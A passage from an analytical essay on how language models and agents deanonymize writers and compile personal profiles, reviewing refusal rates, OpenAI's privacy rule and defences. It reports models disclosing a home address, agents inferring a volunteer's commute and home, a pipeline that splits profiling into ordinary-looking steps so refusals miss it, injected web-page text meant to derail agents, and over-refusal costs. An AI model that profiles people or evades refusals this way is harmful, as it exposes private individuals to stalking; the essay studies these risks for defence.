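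Together, the results suggest that an agent can often identify someone who writes a lot about a distinctive life, but usually fails otherwise. Marta is somewhere in between, because a night-shift nurse who gardens and runs is fairly distinctive in a small town but much less so in a big city.

### Recognising a writer from memory

The models were probably trained on much of Reddit and Hacker News, so they might have memorised the answers. Lermen and colleagues reply that letting a model reason for longer improved the results, which memorisation alone wouldn't explain. They add that memorisation would make little difference to the victim, since real attackers use models trained on the same websites.

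Newer work undermines the first reply and strengthens the second. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and asked who wrote it, without web search or a list of suspects. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 55% of 15,136 anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference. The reviews had never been public, so the model can't have memorised them. It apparently recognised the reviewers from their other writing.

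It also gave the right username for 31% of 1,258 recent Reddit comments. The share rose to 69% for people who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the past year, and fell to 2% for those who hadn't posted there. The same ability could link a throwaway account to the writer's main one, even without revealing the writer's name.

Fable 5.2's accuracy also rose with more reasoning on accounts it rated as slightly familiar, from 8% at the lowest setting to 38% at the highest. Extra reasoning can evidently help a model retrieve a faint memory, so an improvement from reasoning doesn't rule out that the model relied on memory.

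People find it hard to work out who wrote a text. The 2026 study *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* compared human researchers with language models on anonymised scientific papers, starting from a few hunches about the author. The researchers were right 11% of the time and the models 42%.

Recognition from memory is mainly a risk for people who have published a lot under one name. The models almost never identified writers they hadn't learned about in training, and Marta is probably one of those writers. An agent that searches the web doesn't need to have learned about her beforehand.

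### Defences

Writers can protect themselves by editing their text, but only if they can tell which remarks are revealing. In *Beyond PII* (2025), participants read short texts and chose the attributes they thought a language model could infer. They found location easiest to spot and occupation hardest, and they often flagged attributes that weren't inferable. Someone who edits based on such guesses may delete harmless remarks and leave the revealing ones.

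A language model can do the rewriting instead, and Lermen and colleagues cite later work by Staab's group as a promising example. This gives only partial protection. When Desai and colleagues had a model disguise the style of Reddit comments while keeping their meaning, Claude Opus 5.5's success rate at naming the account fell from 17% to 10%. For 34 stories by authors very familiar to the model, it named the writer of 32 before the rewriting and about 28 after. The content still helped identify the writer, and removing it too would leave little worth posting.

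Websites can make posts harder to collect in bulk, which Lermen, in *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, considers the most effective short-term measure. Lermen recommends limiting automated access, detecting scraping and restricting bulk exports. These steps would slow down someone who wants to unmask thousands of users, but would do little against a stalker who can copy one person's posts by hand.

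Organisations that publish interviews or chat logs would do better to use an AI agent to try to re-identify the people in them before release, because they can't take the data back afterwards.

AI companies could also instruct their models not to identify people. Ko and colleagues tested this with invented tables of records that had one person in common. Even when users asked only for a routine analysis, Claude 4.5 linked that person's records in 77% of cases. A privacy instruction cut that to 7%. When users named a target, the instruction cut Claude 4.5's successful links from 98% to 3% and GPT-5's to 2%. Its effect on legitimate work depended heavily on the model. Claude 4.5's score for completing the legitimate task fell from 0.99 to 0.45, while GPT-5's fell only from 0.87 to 0.82.

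Without such an instruction, refusals are still rare. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 refused most often in the tests by Desai and colleagues, each declining under 2% of texts. The product around the model also matters. Fable 5.2 gave no answer for about a quarter of the Reddit comments when used through Anthropic's coding tool, compared with 1% when the researchers queried the model directly.

Lermen and colleagues doubt that model refusals will do much to stop systems like theirs. Their system splits the work into summarising, searching and ranking, and each of those requests looks ordinary on its own.

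## What chatbots are told to refuse, and a test of whether they do

A refusal can protect Marta only if a company has told its model what to refuse and the model recognises such a request. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave. Its rule "Protect people's privacy" tells models to refuse requests for another person's private or sensitive details, even when those details are already on the web.

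OpenAI rejects the "already public" argument with that clause. It also gives the rule root authority, the highest of five levels. Instructions from developers and users rank lower, so neither a user nor a company that builds a people-search app on an OpenAI model is supposed to be able to switch the rule off.

This wording dates from October 2025, and OpenAI revised the document in December 2025 and August 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list the main changes in each revision, and privacy isn't among them, so the rule is probably much the same. Its exact words may have changed, because the notes also mention minor edits without describing them.

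OpenAI admits that its released models don't yet fully follow the document. ChatGPT broke the rule, on almost any reading of it, when it looked up a professor's home address in property records and gave the address to a user.

### A fixed ban on something that depends on context

OpenAI explains the rule mostly through examples. If a user in Toronto asks for the mayor's phone number and email address, the model should give her office details. If the user then asks for her personal mobile number, the model should decline and offer to help through official channels. Someone looking for estate agents in a Texas town should get a list with contact information, presumably because estate agents want potential clients to contact them.

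In another example, a user hoping for a business partnership asks for the email addresses, home addresses, phone numbers, social security numbers and credit card details of everyone at a company. The model should withhold the private details and suggest a better way to approach the company. It should not collect names, guess email addresses or look up homes in property records.

The last example is an exception, in which the model should comply. A user uploads an alumni directory and asks for a spreadsheet with only the names, class years and phone numbers. The user already has the information, and rearranging it adds little risk. OpenAI tells the model to assume that users have the right to whatever they upload. This helps legitimate users such as an alumni office, but someone with a stolen customer list could make the same request. OpenAI says it may monitor for misuse or block requests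 by other means.

OpenAI describes five wrong answers across these examples. Four refuse too much, and only the one about the company's employees reveals too much. So although the rule reads like a strict ban, OpenAI seems at least as worried about models that apply it too broadly as about models that break it.

OpenAI's rule allows no exceptions based on context, apart from the one for material that the user supplies. It specifically rules out an exception for good cause, even for research that seems legitimate. But OpenAI also states that whether information is private "depends in part on context", so what the rule prohibits can still vary with context.

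The two statements are compatible if context is used only to decide whether a detail is private. In Nissenbaum's terms, the model's decision would depend on the subject and the type of information, but not on the recipient or the recipient's reasons. For example, the model would give a mayor's office number to anyone who asked, but would refuse every request for a nurse's home address. A stalker would gain nothing by inventing a story, but a process server with a genuine court order would also be refused.

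However, OpenAI never says that the user's purpose is irrelevant to what counts as private. A model could reasonably decide that the name on a property deed isn't private when a prospective tenant wants to check whether the landlord is genuine. A stalker could then get the name by pretending to be a prospective tenant.

Asking users why they want the information would not solve this, since they can lie, but it might deter some of them. Vermont's data broker law relies partly on such a question. OpenAI tells its models never to ask about intent to decide whether to comply. That instruction comes from its rule on illicit behaviour and applies to requests that no other rule forbids.

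As part of the privacy rule, OpenAI wants models to cite a source for any personal data they provide, where possible. This could help people like the Spanish engineer who got calls meant for a pharmacy, because callers who saw that the number didn't come from the pharmacy's own website might have hesitated to dial it.

### Inference and aggregation

The rule clearly covers retrieval, but OpenAI doesn't mention inference in it. Suppose a stalker pastes Marta's gardening posts into ChatGPT and asks which city she lives in. The exception for material supplied by the user allows the model to analyse text, but not to add new private information. Marta never named her city, so the answer would be new and the exception shouldn't apply. The model should therefore refuse if her city is private, but OpenAI gives no example that settles this, and for most people a city probably isn't private.

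Aggregation is harder still. In the example about the company's employees, the worst answer compiles details from several places, but the user had asked for home addresses and card numbers, which the model should withhold even if it found them all on one page. By contrast, a model that separately checks Marta's ward, the deed to her house and her remarks about gardening after night shifts might find nothing very private, and still tell a burglar when the house is empty by combining them.

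People seem to mind this kind of compilation most. Chen and colleagues asked 60 participants to rate different intrusions by a stranger, and the participants rated conclusions drawn from several sources as significantly more invasive than inferences from a single source. They disagreed widely about whether looking into public information invades privacy at all. A rule based on whether each fact is private therefore gives the least guidance about compilation.

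Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, instead lists values for the model to weigh against each other, including individual privacy, freedom from undue surveillance and access to information. A model that weighs values can object to a profile made up entirely of public facts, but it is harder to predict, and a user with a persuasive story may be able to change its decision. xAI's terms of service ban using Grok to violate someone's privacy. This gives the company grounds to act against a user, but doesn't by itself make Grok withhold an address.

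### Profiles of 30 computer scientists

*Profiling for Pennies*, the May 2026 study by Chen and colleagues, directly tested whether models refuse to profile people. The researchers randomly chose 30 first authors from a recent computer science conference and got their consent. They gave each system only a person's name and main affiliation, had it compile a profile, and checked every fact by hand.

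The researchers tested commercial models without web search, with web search, and in "deep research" modes, where a chatbot runs many searches before it writes a report. They also built their own agent, which could run on several models.

| How the model worked | Refused nobody | Refused some or all |
|---|---|---|
| No web search | DeepSeek V3 | GPT-4o 10%, Doubao 1.5 Pro 70%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 70%, Qwen3 Coder 97% |
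| Web search | DeepSeek V3, Doubao 1.5 Pro, Qwen3 Coder, GPT-4o, Perplexity | None |
| Web search with extra reasoning | DeepSeek R1, Doubao 1.5 Pro, Qwen3 Coder, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o | None |
| Deep research | Doubao 1.5 Pro, Qwen3 Coder, Meta AI, Perplexity | Gemini 2.5 Pro 100% |
| The researchers' own agent | None | Gemini 2.5 Pro 3%, GPT-4.1 3%, Qwen3 17%, GPT-4o 30% |

The models stopped refusing once they could search, which is when they became able to expose someone. The researchers conclude that the models lacked a safeguard for such requests, and they are probably right. But the high refusal rates without search may not show much caution either, since a model that can't search may decline simply because it has no information about a junior researcher. DeepSeek V3 never declined, and none of the facts it gave without search were correct.

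Gemini's results varied the most between setups. The same model refused all 30 requests in deep research mode, none with ordinary search and reasoning, and one as part of the researchers' agent. Google had probably added a safeguard to the deep research product that didn't apply elsewhere. If so, a refusal rate applies only to a product in a particular mode, and a single figure for "Gemini" would be misleading.

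A model that answers doesn't necessarily expose anyone, because its answers may be wrong. With ordinary search, 71% of GPT-4o's claims were correct, compared with 3% of DeepSeek V3's. Meta AI's deep research mode made about 18 claims per person, fewer than 1% of them correct. Such a profile reveals little about its subject, but a reader who believes it might still harm that person.

The researchers' agent was much more thorough. They compared it with three computer science PhD students, whom they call human experts.

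| Who compiled the profile | Facts per person | Correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with search and reasoning | 9 | 92% | 4.6 minutes |
| Agent running on GPT-4o | 70 | 92% | 5.3 minutes |
| Agent running on GPT-4.1 | 101 | 79% | 13.5 minutes |
| Agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93% | 20.9 minutes |
| PhD students | 15 | 100% | 18.2 minutes |

The study's abstract reports over 90% accuracy within ten minutes for under $3. The cost figure comes from the Gemini 2.5 Pro version, which took about 21 minutes, slightly longer than the students did. The GPT-4o version met the time limit and was just as accurate, but it refused requests about nine of the 30 people. The abstract therefore combines the best results from different versions. The extra time matters little to a stalker, who can easily wait 20 minutes.

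The agent found more correct facts than the students, but its lead is hard to interpret. The Gemini version produced about 89 correct facts and seven wrong ones per person, while the students produced 15 correct facts and no wrong ones. Someone trying to find one particular person might prefer the students' shorter list. Professional investigators might also have found more than the PhD students did.

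### What kind of people, and what kind of facts

Academics are unusually easy to profile because universities and publishers put their work history online. The researchers chose them partly for that reason, as something close to a worst case. The agent mostly found information about achievements, careers and online accounts. Much of this belongs on a CV, and a conference organiser or prospective student might have good reason to ask for it. A model that refused to describe a scientist's published work would fail at an ordinary task, so a 0% refusal rate on such requests is not in itself alarming.

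The agent also found information that a CV wouldn't include. Chen and colleagues repeated the test with 30 volunteers of various ages and occupations. Running on GPT-4.1, the agent did not refuse any of the searches and found an average of 68 facts per person in six minutes. The volunteers confirmed 92% of them. From one volunteer's public posts, the agent worked out their weekly commute, where their family home was and roughly how wealthy they were. The volunteer confirmed all this and was shocked, because no single post had revealed it.

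Including this second group partly addresses the objection about academics, although people who volunteer for a privacy audit may not be typical either. GPT-4.1's accuracy also rose from 79% to 92%, which is odd because ordinary people should be harder to profile than scientists. Perhaps the volunteers recognised facts that outside checkers couldn't have verified, or were more lenient.

The sample of 30 people is small, so even if a model refuses none of the 30 requests, its true refusal rate could be as high as about 10%. The models are also old. OpenAI retired GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT in February 2026, three months before the study appeared. Newer models may refuse more often, but there is little evidence and it is mixed. When Desai and colleagues asked recent Claude models to identify a writer, the models rarely declined, but Claude and Grok both refused to give Novak his own phone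 number.

### Defences that barely worked

Chen and colleagues first tried the simplest defence open to an AI company, a standing instruction to refuse tasks that invade privacy. They tested it on four models at four stages of the agent's work, from rating search results to drawing conclusions. It blocked no attempts in 15 of the 16 combinations. With GPT-4o at the reasoning stage, it blocked 7% of attempts, a figure that includes garbled output as well as refusals.

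Ko and colleagues had much better results with their privacy instruction. This may be partly because they used newer models, and probably also because their models could see the whole task. In the agent built by Chen and colleagues, each request looks like routine data processing, such as extracting the facts from a page. Lermen and colleagues predicted this problem with refusals. It suggests that a company would have to examine the whole series of requests to recognise that someone is compiling a profile. Chen and colleagues recommend filters that do this but didn't test any.

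They also tested whether people could protect themselves from profiling by adding text to their personal web pages that tells an AI system to ignore its task or gives it false information. The defence's highest success rate was 0.23%. It would barely help someone like Marta, who also doesn't control the pages that her hospital and her running club publish.

The remaining proposals are for those publishers, who could leave full names out of prize announcements, stop linking people's accounts on different sites, and strip hidden data from files before posting them. Of 49 images that the agent collected, seven still contained hidden details such as the camera model and, in some cases, the location. The researchers didn't measure how much these steps would help, but the steps are plausible because they remove the material that a profile depends on, whichever model compiles it.

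### When refusing is worth it

Whether a model should refuse a certain kind of request depends on four quantities. Let *p* be the share of people making the request who mean harm, *H* the harm that one of them would do with the answer, *q* the chance that a refusal stops them, and *C* the cost of turning away someone with a good reason. On average, refusing does more good than harm if

*p* × *q* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

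Suppose that giving a stalker a home address does 1,000 times as much harm as refusing an honest user, and that a refusal stops one stalker in ten. Refusing is then worthwhile if more than about 1% of the people asking are stalkers. If a summary of someone's career could do only twice as much harm as a refusal, and refusing still stopped one harmful user in ten, it would be worthwhile only if more than 83% of the people asking meant harm. These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured how many of the people asking mean harm, but they show why a model can reasonably treat the two requests differently.

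The most disputed quantity is *q*. Anyone can buy an address from a people-search site for about a dollar, so a refusal may only delay a determined stalker. It might be more likely to stop someone who is angry late at night and hasn't planned anything. *q* also depends on other companies, because a refusal from ChatGPT is less effective if Grok will answer the same question.

Refusing can also do harm, because some of the people who most need this information are potential victims. A woman hiding from a former partner may want to know what a stranger could find out about her, which takes the same search a stalker would run. Chen and colleagues used their agent's reports to help volunteers send deletion requests to publishers and platforms, and got the original pages and later copies removed. They could not have done this with a model that refused to profile anyone.

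Requests about spyware and tracking raise the same problem. *AI chatbots are falling prey to manipulative prompts* (Mehrotra, 2026) warns that such prompts could lead chatbots to help stalkers spy on their victims. But a victim who wants to find a tracker on her phone needs some of the same information as the stalker who put it there.

*Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) tested four models on questions about technology-facilitated abuse, using prompts that emphasised the survivor's safety. It rated 81% of the answers ineffective, inaccurate or incomplete, and found that 60% left out critical safety warnings. These figures measure the quality of the answers, not how often the models refused. They suggest that a company could lower its chatbot's refusal rate without doing much to help the people it had been turning away.

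Companies may also hear more about unnecessary refusals than about improper disclosures. A user who is refused notices at once and can complain, but Marta isn't part of the conversation and may never learn that a chatbot gave out her address.

A model that refuses a request can still help by offering something else, as OpenAI wants its models to do when a user asks for the mayor's mobile number. It could give a workplace's main phone number instead of an employee's home address, or explain how to have court papers served. For the sister who lost touch decades ago, it could suggest a tracing service that asks the missing person before passing on any details.

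The instruction that Ko and colleagues tested made both models much safer, but it reduced Claude 4.5's legitimate work far more than GPT-5's. A useful test of a chatbot's caution would therefore include both harmful and legitimate requests about the same people and report how often the chatbot refuses each kind.
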